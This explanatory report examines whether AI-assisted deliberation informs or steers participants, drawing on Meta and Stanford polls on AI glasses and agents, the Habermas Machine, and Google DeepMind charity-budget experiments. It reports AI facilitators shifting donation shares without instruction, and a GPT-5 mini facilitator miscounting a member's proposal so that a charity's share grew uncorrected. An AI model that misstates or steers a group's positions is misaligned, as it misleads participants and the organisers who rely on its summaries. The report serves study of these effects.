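# Does AI-assisted public deliberation inform participants or steer their views?

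## How AI-assisted deliberation works, and what counts as steering

AI-assisted public deliberation is organised discussion among ordinary people in which software does part of the work trained staff would otherwise do. Participants learn about a policy question, discuss it in small groups and tell the organisers where they stand. The best-known format is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s. Organisers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and hear answers from experts, then survey them again. Organisers have used deliberative polls on energy policy in Texas and constitutional change in Mongolia, and since at least 2023 technology companies have used them to ask how AI systems should behave.

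Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) explain in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* that the second survey should show what people would think about a topic if they could consider it under good conditions. Their platform at Stanford University automatically moderates such discussions over video, and more than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. Answers often change between the two surveys. The second survey is a better guide to public opinion than the first if facts and arguments changed people's answers, but it mostly reflects the influence of the process if the process itself pushed people one way.

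### One deliberation, stage by stage

In November 2025, Meta and Stanford ran a deliberative poll on AI glasses with 319 people in the United States, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published the results in June 2026. The poll is a good example, but recruitment is easier to follow in an earlier Meta forum on chatbots, which *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) documents person by person.

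For the American part of the chatbot forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,082 people, of whom 1,357 expressed interest in deliberating. The organisers invited 968 of these and kept the other 389 as a control group of comparable people who would answer the same surveys without deliberating. In total, 393 people deliberated, fewer than one in ten of those interviewed. YouGov weighted the sample to match the country on age, gender, race and education, but weighting cannot correct for the participants all being willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

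In the first survey, taken before the event, participants rate how much they support each policy statement on a list and answer some factual questions. One statement in the glasses forum was that no rules should govern how people use the glasses in public.

Participants then receive background material with arguments for and against each proposal. For the glasses forum, an advisory committee vetted this material and supplied many of the experts for the later panels, so its idea of balance influenced both. Participants could also ask questions of a chatbot loaded only with the briefing material, and 56.5% did.

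**Small groups.** Groups of about ten meet by video on the Stanford platform. It manages a speaking queue with 45-second turns, prompts people who have been quiet, steps in when someone is uncivil and moves the group through the agenda. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), a paper by the platform's makers, calls it "AI-assisted" rather than AI-facilitated because the group makes the decisions at crucial points. For example, members vote on whether they have covered the arguments for and against a proposal.

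**Expert session.** Each group picks questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Gelauff and colleagues report that software can now merge similar questions from many groups within minutes. This saves time, but it also means that an algorithm partly determines what the experts hear.

**Second survey.** Participants answer the original questions again in private, and they don't have to reach agreement. In the glasses forum, the share who could define an AI "hallucination" rose from 38% to 55%, while the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%. Participants had learned the subject's vocabulary better than its workings, which is a reason for caution in calling their final answers "informed".

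**Report to the company.** Stanford analyses the surveys and transcripts, and the sponsor decides what to take from them. A parallel forum on AI agents (software that acts on a user's behalf) had 503 participants in the United States and India. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) condensed the results into four findings. One was that people were wary of agents in high-risk medical and financial tasks but more open to them with safeguards such as final approval by the user. Anyone who reads only the summary has to trust the sponsor's choice of what to include.

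### Which jobs give the AI influence over content

"AI-assisted" covers jobs that give software very different amounts of power over a discussion. The simplest is managing speaking turns. A queue with a timer doesn't process what anyone says, but it does affect whose arguments the group hears and how long they can be. Even this job tends to expand. The Stanford platform's private prompts to quiet participants can now include a suggested argument, chosen because the group has discussed it least. This goes beyond managing turns, though there is a decent case for it, since a group that has missed an argument is worse informed. One in five participants in the glasses forum agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. They may have been mistaken, and the figure doesn't show what they had noticed.

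A facilitator, human or software, runs a live discussion by giving people turns to speak, asking questions and summarising. The questions and summaries affect the content of the discussion. A summary that puts one member's point first and omits another's changes what the group talks about next, even if every word is accurate.

Software has even more power when it drafts the group's statement. An AI mediator reads participants' written opinions and drafts a statement the group might endorse. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, the Habermas Machine. A language model writes a batch of candidate statements, for instance 32, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them, based on that person's written opinion. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The group then criticizes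 the winning statement in writing, and the system uses the criticisms to produce a revised draft. Participants can reject a draft, but a model writes the drafts they see and a simulated vote selects them.

A chatbot that answers questions about the briefing still selects which passages to use, although it looks safer because the organisers control its source material. If someone asks whether AI glasses threaten privacy, the answer emphasises some passages and omits others, and another participant who words the question differently may get a different selection.

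An AI system has the most freedom when it talks with one participant at a time. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), American participants discussed policy proposals with one of six commercial models for ten minutes on average. The system writes half of what the participant reads in such a conversation, and no other participant or expert is there to object.

*New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) also covers translation and help with writing. It raises the question of whether the AI alters some ideas more than others, which would be a useful test for any of these jobs.

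### Six terms

Arguments about these events go wrong when people use "influence" for everything, so the words need fixed meanings.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Changing someone's view through facts or reasons that the person can examine and accept or reject | A pharmacist shows a customer the warning that two medicines interact, and the customer picks another one |
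| Steering | Moving opinions or decisions in a particular direction through a feature of the process, whether or not anyone intended it | A canteen puts the salads at the front of the counter and sells more salad |
| Persuasion | A change in what a person privately believes, brought about by reasons | A friend works out the hotel costs, and you come to believe that the night train is cheaper than flying |
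| Conformity | A change in what a person says or chooses in order to fit in with others, with or without a change of belief | A diner who wanted dessert skips it because nobody else at the table orders one |
| Demand effect | A change in answers that arises because participants guess what the organisers want and supply it | The cook asks about the soup, and the guest calls it delicious |
| Framing effect | A change in answers caused by how a question or choice is presented, with its substance unchanged | Shoppers prefer yoghurt with the label "95% fat-free" to the same yoghurt with the label "5% fat" |

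Persuading people and informing them overlap, but they are not the same. An invented statistic can change what people sincerely believe without informing them.

A briefing can inform participants and steer them at the same time. Suppose a briefing on AI glasses contains six true facts about the privacy of bystanders but leaves out how automatic recording could help people with disabilities, a use that participants in the glasses forum brought up themselves. Readers could verify every fact, think it over, and turn against automatic recording for reasons they would defend, but the selection of facts would still have steered them. Even careful writers cannot avoid this, because every briefing leaves things out. Hewitt and colleagues, who regard deliberative polling as a good standard for legitimate influence, concede that experts cannot choose briefing facts from a "view from nowhere".

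AI facilitators can steer a group without anyone intending it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed how to split a real donation budget among charities. In the larger experiment, every group held three discussions in random order: one with no facilitator, one with an AI facilitator instructed to summarise, and one with an AI facilitator instructed to catch common failures such as drifting off topic. Facilitation did not increase agreement, which was the outcome under study, but across the experiments it shifted the share of the budget given to certain charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. This analysis was exploratory, so the exact size of the shift needs to be confirmed by another study. Nothing in the design called for favouring one charity over another, so asking the organisers about their intentions would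 not have revealed the shift.

### Two older distinctions: why people move, and how deeply

Participants also influence one another, with or without software. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two reasons people move towards a group's view. Informational influence is accepting what others say "as evidence about reality". Normative influence is conforming to what others expect, typically to win approval or avoid ridicule. The textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* gives the example of a traveller who follows the crowd to the baggage carousel. This is informational influence, because she is using the other passengers as evidence of where to go rather than trying to be liked.

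Deutsch and Gerard tested the idea on 101 students, who had to match the length of a line to one of three others. The task was easy, but on 24 of 36 trials three confederates posing as participants all gave the same wrong answer. Students who sat face to face with the confederates repeated the wrong answer 7.1 times on average, and students who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons did so 5.9 times. In another version, students were just as anonymous, but the experimenters told them that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, and the average rose to 12.5. Nearly half of those students mentioned, without being asked, that they felt an obligation to the others. When students wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's, the average fell below three.

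The ticket result should worry organisers most, because a reward for accuracy made people less accurate, apparently by turning strangers into a team. A process that asks a group to produce a joint statement probably creates more of this pressure to conform than a deliberative poll, in which nobody has to agree. The experiment does not cleanly separate the two influences, though. The errors that remained behind the partitions could have come from trust in the others' eyesight, or from some students not realising they were anonymous. Deutsch and Gerard note that the two influences commonly occur together.

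Herbert Kelman's distinction between compliance and internalisation concerns what remains once the source of influence has gone. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, defines compliance as accepting influence to get a favourable reaction from another person or group, and internalisation as accepting it because the new position fits one's own values. A third process, identification, lies between them and means accepting influence to maintain a valued relationship. Kelman tested the distinction in a 1958 experiment in which Black college freshmen heard a recorded interview about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. The speaker either had power over rewards and punishments, was attractive, or was credible. All the students then filled in three questionnaires under different conditions. The powerful speaker's effect appeared only when the speaker would be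 able to see the answers, while the credible speaker's effect appeared whether or not the speaker would see them.

The two distinctions only partly match, because normative influence often leads to compliance but informational influence doesn't always lead to a considered view. A participant might turn against AI glasses because nine sensible people in her group did. Her belief would have changed, and she would express it even in a secret ballot, but she would have learned no fact about the glasses that she could examine. If a summary overstated how far the nine agreed, the facilitator would have created part of her evidence.

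### What a one-point shift can mean

In the glasses forum, average support for having no rules in public fell from 4.24 to 3.20 on a ten-point scale, one of the largest shifts of the event. Five participants could each lower their answer by a point for different reasons, and their answers would look the same in the data. One reads about the privacy of bystanders and finds the argument convincing. Another notices that most of her group favours rules and assumes they have good reasons. A third doesn't want to look like someone who films strangers, so he speaks in favour of rules for two days and then answers the survey the same way. A fourth assumes that people who organise a forum about rules must want rules. A fifth is persuaded by a briefing whose selection of facts leans towards regulation.

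The way a question is presented can also change the size of the measured shift in opinion. When the same participants rated the statement again while imagining a future in which AI glasses are common, average support fell from 3.86 to 3.26, a drop of 0.6 instead of 1.04. The difference is not purely a framing effect, because people can sensibly want different rules for a world full of cameras. But a sponsor could truthfully report either drop as the public's change of mind about rules.

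Hewitt and colleagues found that one-to-one conversations with AI shifted average opinion in broadly the same directions as earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals, but they warn that this doesn't show the same mechanism was at work. One reason for caution is that participants' opinions moved closer together in the original polls but slightly further apart after the conversations with AI.

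## Choosing the question, the options and the briefing material

Participants can change their minds during deliberation, but they have little say over what the organisers present to them. Before the small groups meet, the organisers have chosen the question, written the proposals, summarised the arguments, invited the experts and set the answer scale. The forum on AI glasses is a useful case because the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab published the exact wording of the proposals and full tables of the answers.

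### The sponsor and its question

Meta sells AI glasses and, according to its *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* (2026), briefs its wearables product teams on the forum's findings. One of the guiding questions was "How do you think expectations of privacy evolve as Wearables become more ubiquitous?" This wording presupposes that the glasses will spread and focuses on how people's expectations will adapt. An organiser could have covered the same topic by asking where people should be able to wear the glasses, given the privacy that others expect.

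The question at Meta's October 2024 forum had a similar slant. Chang and colleagues report that participants deliberated on "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?" Its premise was that agents should be proactive, so anyone who wanted an agent to wait for instructions first had to challenge the question.

Questions that begin with "how" are reasonable if a company wants design advice, but they become a problem when someone cites the answers as public consent to the product. In June 2026 the glasses findings were the subject of a trade-show roundtable, AWE's *Accelerating Adoption for AI Wearables* (2026). The title suggests that the industry hoped to learn from them how to speed up adoption.

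The usual safeguard against a biased question is an outside partner. Meta says that working with outside experts helps reduce bias, and it shares the design and running of its forums with Stanford. A partner can refuse a loaded question, but the public can't tell whether it did without seeing the drafts. The partners' public summaries are not two independent accounts either. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's press release, *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*, matches Meta's page almost word for word in places, and both give 550 participants where the two country reports add up to 580. A stronger safeguard would be to have a critic of the product write a second guiding question and to publish the drafts of both questions.

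### The list of proposals

The glasses forum offered three proposals about recording. The glasses could always process their surroundings and decide when to record, work out what to record but ask the wearer first, or record only when the wearer told them to. These options differ in how much control the wearer has, and none gives any control to the person being filmed. Participants worried about bystanders, and many thought that wearers in shared private spaces should get other people's consent, but they could not vote for this because no proposal included it. Meta reports that users' own controls had the highest support, but this was also the most protective option on the list.

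The wording also favours some options over others. In the middle proposal, the glasses "interrupt my experience" to ask for permission, which makes asking sound like a nuisance. The full-control proposal has the user give an instruction every time, but doesn't describe this as an interruption.

Participants also rated five proposals for who should decide how people use the glasses in public: people themselves, companies, governments, the AI assistant on the glasses, or nobody, with no rules. Only the proposal that people should decide for themselves included a reassuring phrase, "based on social norms and expectations". It had the most support in the United States, at 67.9% after the event, compared with 38.9% for governments. The phrase probably doesn't explain a gap that wide, but similar wording could matter when results are close.

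In India, where 261 people rated the same proposals in a parallel event, support was close, at 74.1% for governments deciding and 71.4% for people deciding (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Meta summarises this as a "slight preference" for governments, but Stanford's tables report tests of whether each answer changed during the event, not whether support for the two proposals differed.

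The Indian results also show that separate ratings let people support several decision-makers at once. Before the event, 73.3% supported people deciding for themselves, 64.9% supported governments deciding, 62.4% the AI assistant and 57.6% companies. Some respondents may have wanted shared authority, and others may tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes. Either way, a company can't learn from the ratings whose decision should prevail when a government and a wearer disagree. It would help to also ask people to rank the options, give every option the same grammatical form, and let opponents of the product write at least one proposal they would support.

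### The same proposals, now and in ten years

Participants rated the three recording proposals twice, once as they stood and once while imagining a world ten years from now in which people commonly wear AI glasses. The table shows the American results, with support before and after the event and the change in the average rating.

| Proposal | Support, present-day wording | Change in average | Support, ten-years-ahead wording | Change in average |
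|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses decide when to record | 18.2% → 16.0% | −0.76 | 21.8% → 16.2% | −0.61 |
| Glasses ask before recording | 41.3% → 46.0% | +0.04 | 46.9% → 40.5% | −0.43 |
| Wearer controls recording | 72.5% → 85.5% | +0.64 | 74.1% → 82.6% | +0.50 |

Participants preferred control by the wearer under both wordings, so a company can rely on that result with some confidence, subject to the limits of the list. The result for glasses that ask first is less reliable. Average support rose with one wording and fell with the other, but neither change is statistically significant (p = 0.87 and p = 0.08), so the event produced no clear change on this proposal.

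Sometimes the wording affected people's initial views more than their final ones. Support for letting the AI assistant decide how people use the glasses in public fell from 21.5% to 19.6% under the present-day wording and rose from 14.6% to 19.7% under the future one. Deliberation seems to have moved support in opposite directions, to almost the same final level. Organisers should therefore report final support as prominently as the change in support.

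This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the wording. The future version changes both the date and the number of people wearing glasses, and participants who answered both versions may have tried to be consistent. Giving each participant only one version, chosen at random, would avoid the consistency problem, and a third version could change only the date.

### Arguments for and against

A briefing can list as many arguments for a rule as against it and still slant the discussion, for example by framing those against in terms of personal freedom and those for in terms of paperwork. Organisers often rely on discussion to correct this, since participants can point out what the briefing missed.

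Druckman and Nelson tested that hope in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003). Participants read an article that presented US campaign finance reform as a matter of either free speech or special interests. Some then gave their opinions without discussion. Others first talked with people who had read the same version, or in groups that mixed the two. The version people had read affected their opinions if they had no discussion or talked only with others who had read the same one, but this effect disappeared in the mixed groups. Ten days later, it had faded among the other participants too.

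Deliberative polls don't normally create mixed groups, where the results were more encouraging. Everyone receives the same briefing, so the groups resemble those in which discussion failed to help. Participants' own experience supplies some rival frames, though less reliably on a new product than on abortion or taxes. The ten-day result is also a problem for these polls, because organisers usually run the second survey as the event ends, when any effect of the briefing's framing would still be fresh. Surveying participants again a few weeks later would show which changes lasted.

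Later work supports the finding about mixed groups but suggests that the timing of messages also matters. In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), Druckman described the same outcomes in logically equivalent ways, such as lives saved or lives lost. The choice of description had less effect, and often none, on people who were in mixed groups or heard the rival description. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that competing messages cancelled out when people received them together. When the messages were days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one, but those who had thought hard about the first tended to stick with it. Deliberative polls encourage participants to think hard about a briefing before they hear from experts, so the experts may struggle to undo a slant in it.

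Practice in deliberation may make people better at noticing how an issue is framed. *Framing for Democracy* (Kadlec, Sprain and Carcasson, 2012) compared groups of students with different amounts of experience in deliberation and found that the more experienced students were better able to reframe an issue in a deliberative way. Most people a polling firm recruits for a weekend of deliberation lack that experience.

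The forum's chatbot could not fill gaps in the briefing either, because it declined questions the briefing didn't cover. In India, 85.2% of participants used the chatbot.

The easiest safeguard is to have committed supporters and opponents mark up the draft briefing, and to revise it until both sides accept that it states their case properly. A more demanding one, borrowed from Druckman and Nelson, is to write two defensible briefings with different emphases, assign them to participants at random and compare the results. If the answers differ, the emphasis has influenced them. Discussion in groups that mix readers of both versions may then correct for this influence.

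### Selecting arguments by a published rule

A committee can vet a dozen arguments, but not the thousands that a large online poll may attract, so software has to choose which ones each participant sees. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, propose that the software use a published formula whose results anyone can recalculate, rather than a model's judgement of which arguments are best.

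They set seven conditions for the formula that selects arguments. The same evidence must always produce the same selection, and an argument's score may depend only on that argument and the ones it links to. The formula must not use an argument's text or the identity of its author. Auditors must be able to reconstruct every past selection and break every score into its parts. Participants must be able to set the weights.

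The formula starts with the number of voters who cited an argument in support of their vote. It then adds credit for the arguments that it reinforces or rebuts:

score = own endorsements + α × (endorsements of the arguments it reinforces) + β × (endorsements of the arguments it rebuts)

A further weight on each link, set to 1 here, guards against manipulation. Syed and colleagues illustrate the formula with a vote on extending a city's night buses, using α = β = 0.5. These are the arguments in favour:

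| Argument | Endorsements | Link | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift workers are stranded after 23:00 | 46 | None | 46 |
| Night buses reduce drink-driving crashes | 31 | Rebuts the complaint about depot noise (9) | 35.5 |
| The city already has the buses, so the extra cost is small | 12 | Rebuts "the subsidy competes with school repairs" (39) | 31.5 |
| Shift workers mostly have low incomes | 4 | Reinforces the argument about stranded workers (46) | 27 |
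| Fewer cars at night means lower emissions | 3 | None | 3 |

If the screen has room for two arguments per side, voters see the supporting arguments about stranded workers and crashes, and the opposing arguments that demand is low and that the subsidy competes with school repairs. The reply to the point about school repairs ranks third among the supporting arguments, so voters don't see it, though the formula makes the omission easy to explain. A voter who raised β above about 0.63 would see that reply in place of the argument about crashes, but she would have to know that the setting was worth changing.

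Syed and colleagues tested the rule on simulated voters. With 1,000 voters and 20 arguments shown per side, the rule's selections covered 80.6% of the distinct reasons in the final pool. A comparison method that used labels stating each argument's reasons covered 83.7%, so ignoring the content lowered coverage by about three percentage points. The rule covered more reasons than random selection when many submissions gave no reason, but about the same number when every submission gave real reasons.

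Coordinated groups were a greater threat. When a quarter of the voters flooded the poll with near-identical arguments, coverage fell to about 22% if every link counted equally, and to 37% if links asserted by many different people counted for more. (The paper's abstract gives higher figures, 34% and 44%.) Random selection still covered 44%, because it ignores the endorsements that such a group can inflate. The formula did better at the top of the list, which matters if people stop reading early. Its first five arguments covered 32% of the reasons, compared with 19% for random selection.

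The simulated voters never changed their opinions, so the tests measure what people would see, not whether it would inform them. Syed and colleagues assume that nobody can create fake identities, and they leave open whether ranking by endorsements disadvantages minority views. A new argument with no endorsements and no links to popular ones scores zero. The formula also doesn't use the text of an argument, so popular false claims rank as highly as popular true ones.

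Syed and colleagues compare the rule to the secret ballot, which people defend for reasons other than accuracy. The case for the rule likewise doesn't depend on its choosing better arguments than a model would. In a binding vote, a participant who suspects that the software buried her side's case needs a way to check, and a published rule provides one. In a deliberative poll, it would make sense to have people check the arguments for factual accuracy first, then apply the rule to those that pass.

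### Experts, and what participants learn

*Experts and evidence in deliberation*, a case study of citizens' juries, notes that organisers lack guidance on how to find and select expert witnesses. Where one committee shapes both the briefing and the panel, as in the glasses forum, organisers can let groups on opposing sides nominate speakers, and can publish who funds each speaker.

Live experts may matter less than organisers assume. *We dropped the expert Q&A from half our workshops. It barely mattered* describes an experiment by Nesta, a British innovation foundation, which ran 36 workshops on AI in public services with 280 randomly assigned people. Half the workshops included a Q&A with an independent expert. Attitudes such as trust in public-sector AI and comfort with it rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale with or without the Q&A. Nesta suggests that nine short videos, which all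 participants watched, had already answered most of their questions.

If so, the prepared material deserves closer scrutiny than the panel. Nesta acknowledges that its experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. The experiment also used a single expert, whereas a deliberative poll uses a panel whose members disagree. Nesta didn't measure whether participants became better informed.

The glasses forum tested participants' knowledge with five multiple-choice questions. The share who correctly described "frontier AI", a term for the most advanced models, rose from 51.2% to 78.7%, and the share who correctly described AI wearables rose from 46.1% to 60.3%. The briefing defined both terms. Correct answers on how AI models learn rose only from 40.0% to 47.2%. Correct answers on what data language models use rose from 12.0% to 13.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This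 lack of improvement mattered because the forum also asked people about sharing personal data in exchange for better AI.

Knowing what "frontier AI" means doesn't help anyone decide whether strangers should be allowed to film them with smart glasses. A better test would cover facts that matter for judging the proposals, such as who can see a recording and how long the company keeps it. Each side could contribute the facts it considers most important, and the results would also show whether people had learned one side's facts better than the other's.

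### The answer scale and "don't know"

Participants rated each proposal on a numerical scale or answered "don't know". Stanford reports the average rating and also sorts the answers into "oppose", "in the middle" and "support". These two summaries can give readers different impressions of the same answers.

After the event, more Americans had an opinion on glasses that ask before recording, but the balance of opinion barely changed. "Don't know" answers fell from 14.9% to 4.4%, while support rose from 41.3% to 46.0%, opposition from 29.4% to 32.9%, and the middle group from 14.4% to 16.7%. The rise in support alone would look like modest persuasion, but among people who gave a rating, support was 48.5% before the event and 48.1% afterwards. Their average rating went from 5.565 to 5.606.

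The same calculation gives a larger drop in support for the proposal under the ten-years-ahead wording. Among people who gave a rating, support fell from 53.0% to 43.0%, compared with a published drop from 46.9% to 40.5%.

Support percentages can also miss a real change in opinion. Support for glasses that automatically determine when to record fell only from 18.2% to 16.0%, and Stanford describes it as "consistently low", but opposition rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Fewer "don't know" answers account for part of that rise, though opposition also rose from 63% to 76% among people who gave a rating.

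Organisers can avoid most of this confusion by publishing the full distribution of answers, with and without "don't know", and by showing how the people who first answered "don't know" responded the second time. Full tables also let readers catch errors. The text of Stanford's report on India gives support for self-directed recording after the event as 29.4%, but its table gives 39.4%. The table must be right, because the column adds up to 100% only with 39.4%.

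## Running the discussion: how human and AI facilitators affect the outcome

A facilitator can change what a group decides without giving an opinion, by choosing whom to invite, when to interrupt and which remarks to repeat. People did this work long before software did, so experiments with human facilitators give a first idea of how large the effect can be.

### Human facilitators who take sides

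*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) measured how far facilitators can move a group when they deliberately argue for one side. In 2007, 107 students in a politics course at Yale University voted on their own coursework. They first chose whether to write three short papers or one short and one long paper, and then chose between two kinds of exam. The ballots were secret, the results bound the whole class, and the students didn't know they were in an experiment.

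The students discussed each choice for 15 minutes in 24 small groups. A graduate student facilitated each group and read out a script that was randomly chosen to be either neutral or in favour of one option. Facilitators who took sides made three short statements and could nod or shake their heads, but they could not argue freely. They complained that the script paralysed them.

The percentages and group sizes in the paper give these counts for the vote on papers:

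| Facilitator's script | Students | Preferred the long paper before | Voted for it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41 | 8 | 7 |
| For three short papers | 34 | 4 | 1 |
| For the long paper | 32 | 4 | 12 |

Support for the long paper tripled where the facilitator argued for it, and ended 20.5 percentage points higher than in the neutral groups. Facilitators who argued for short papers had little room to increase support, because about 80% of students already wanted them. In the vote on exams, nearly everyone preferred a midterm to a single cumulative exam, but facilitators who argued for the cumulative exam cut support for the midterm by about 20 points.

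Spada and Vreeland analysed the students as if they had voted independently. But students who have just talked to one another tend to vote alike, so 107 students in 24 groups provide less information than 107 separate people would, and the true margin of error is probably wider than the published one.

The experiment also can't separate informing from steering. The scripts combined an endorsement with reasons, some of which were useful. One was that the professor would let students use the short paper as a draft for the long one. A student who changed her vote because of this had learned something relevant, but from someone who mentioned only one option's advantages.

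Most organisers tell facilitators to be neutral, and the evidence on neutral facilitators' influence is mixed. Spada and Vreeland describe a study of a national deliberation in São Tomé and Príncipe, where differences between facilitators accounted for over a third of the variation in the groups' answers. Opinions there moved towards the facilitators' preferences, although the researchers recorded these preferences only a week later. Another study compared active and passive facilitators who kept their opinions to themselves, and found no robust difference in participants' policy views.

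Rules about speaking turns may also affect the result. Spada and Vreeland randomly assigned discussion rules to the Yale groups. Some groups could talk freely, while others had to let everyone speak once before anyone spoke twice, with a time limit on each turn. In the discussion of papers, the stricter rule raised support for the less popular option by 17 points, whatever the facilitator said, but it had no significant effect in the discussion of exams. The Stanford platform's speaking queue works on a similar principle. Protecting a minority's chance to speak is a good reason for such a rule, but organisers shouldn't assume that it leaves opinions unchanged.

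Spada and Vreeland recommend asking facilitators about their own views beforehand, warning participants that facilitators can influence them, and assigning facilitators to groups at random. Random assignment helps because different facilitators' biases partly cancel out. If 50 facilitators each pushed their group five points in a random direction, the overall result would typically be off by about 0.7 points (5 divided by the square root of 50). If one AI model ran all 50 groups and pushed each of them five points in the same direction, the overall result would be off by five points.

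### Dividing money among charities

Parisi and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found signs of such a lean in two experiments on splitting a donation budget. The first, with 204 participants, compared three AI models. The second, with 675, compared two styles of facilitation with no facilitation. Each group of three people discussed all nine charities, three at a time. For each set, members privately divided a budget among the three charities, chatted by text for five minutes, and privately divided it again. The final splits determined how the researchers donated $7,200.

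Groups that ended closer together had more say over the donation, so participants had a reason to agree whatever they thought. Parisi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that compares how much people differ on the same item with how much the figures differ overall:

α = 1 − (average squared difference between members' figures for the same charity) ÷ (average squared difference between any two of the group's nine figures)

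They then converted it to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = (300α + 100) ÷ 4, with negative scores set to 0

If three members propose splits of 60/20/20, 50/30/20 and 40/40/20, the first average is 133 and the second is 450, so α is about 0.70 and the score is 78. Three members who all propose 50/50/0 score 100, as do three who all propose 40/30/30. The score measures only how closely a group agrees, so a facilitator could move every group towards the same charity without changing it.

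In the second experiment, both facilitators ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The summarising facilitator had instructions to recap views, point out common ground and suggest next steps, but never to propose a split or add an argument. One sample reply in those instructions included the observation that everyone seemed to want to help "people over planet", which shows how easily a recap becomes a statement of the group's priorities.

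The other facilitator, which Parisi and colleagues call principles-based, had instructions to speak only when it noticed one of six problems: low engagement, going off topic, one or two people dominating, agreeing without giving reasons, getting stuck between two splits, and talking past one another. It was supposed to stay silent when unsure.

| Average per discussion | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
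|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in consensus score | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from participants | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from participants | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality of participation (variance in messages per person) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Share given to the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

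Neither facilitator significantly increased consensus. There was little room for improvement, since more than half of the unfacilitated discussions already ended with a perfect score. Participation didn't become more equal either, although the principles-based facilitator invited quieter members to speak 251 times in 225 discussions.

The summarising facilitator wrote 59% of all the words in its discussions. In the first experiment, where the models had only a brief instruction to help the group reach a consensus, GPT-5 mini wrote 85%, or about 580 words in a five-minute discussion.

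Participants nevertheless clearly preferred discussions with a facilitator. Many said that the summaries gave the conversation structure or that the questions made them think, and many praised the facilitators for including everyone. People who cared more about how the money was divided were less likely to prefer having no facilitator. Those who did prefer having none mostly wrote that their group had agreed anyway.

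### How repeating a proposal can move a group

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators moved money by repeating unusual proposals. Repetition can turn a number into an anchor, a figure that pulls people's later judgements towards it, and can make an extreme proposal seem like one of the group's serious options.

Suppose two members want to give a charity 30% and the third wants to give it nothing. If nobody changes their mind, the group's average is 20%. Now suppose the facilitator says that the group has proposals of 30% and 0%, and asks whether there is a midpoint. If the first two members each come down to 22.5%, the average falls to 15%. The facilitator has presented one person's view as half of the debate, without proposing a number or saying anything false.

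One of the published transcripts fits this account. A group in the first experiment was dividing money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One member proposed 40/40/20, another had chosen 50/50/0 but said he could "definitely change", and the third favoured animals without giving a split. The facilitator pointed out that the second proposal would leave the orphans with nothing, and the first member then offered to accept that proposal. The facilitator asked each member to confirm 50/50/0 and announced a unanimous decision 86 seconds after first mentioning that split. It also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a small share for the orphans, and nobody did. The group may well have reached the same decision without the facilitator.

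In another transcript, GPT-5 mini influenced the content much more directly. It opened by proposing three splits, one of which a participant adopted, and then repeatedly calculated averages for the group to accept. One member wrote "40-40-20" and explained that the 20 was for the rainforest charity, but the facilitator counted 40 for that charity. The error raised the charity's share of the proposed compromise from about 14% to 21%, and nobody corrected it before time ran out. Organisers who let software summarise positions should check a sample of the summaries against what people wrote.

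If anchoring on repeated proposals were the main cause, the summarising facilitator should have had the larger effect, since Parisi and colleagues found that it restated proposals most. Yet the allocation to the Global Fund for Women fell more with the principles-based facilitator (5.5 points, compared with 3.8). The difference could be chance, but the transcripts aren't enough to tell. A direct test would randomly vary only whether the facilitator repeats proposals.

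Organisers can reduce the risk without waiting for that test. They can collect everyone's proposal before showing any, show them all at once, and state how many people support each. In the example above, participants would see that two members wanted 30% and one wanted 0%.

### How strong the evidence of steering is

Parisi and colleagues planned their experiments to measure consensus and did not calculate beforehand how many groups the exploratory analysis of individual charities would need. Nine charities and two facilitators gave 18 comparisons with the unfacilitated discussions. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one of these would look significant by chance. The reported result, at p < 0.001, would pass even a strict correction for 18 comparisons, which requires roughly p < 0.003.

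However, the p-value depends on whether the test treated individual people or whole groups as independent. About 75 groups, or about 225 people, discussed the Global Fund for Women under each condition. Members of a group usually ended up with similar splits, so treating them as independent would overstate the evidence. If the members of every group had agreed completely, a result of p = 0.001 would weaken to about p = 0.06.

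Both comparisons used the same unfacilitated groups, so the two facilitators' results don't independently confirm each other either. If those groups happened to be unusually generous to the fund, both facilitators would appear to have lowered its share.

The shift went the other way in the first experiment, where Gemini increased an animal welfare charity's share. But that experiment had no unfacilitated discussions, so the comparison presumably used groups from the second experiment.

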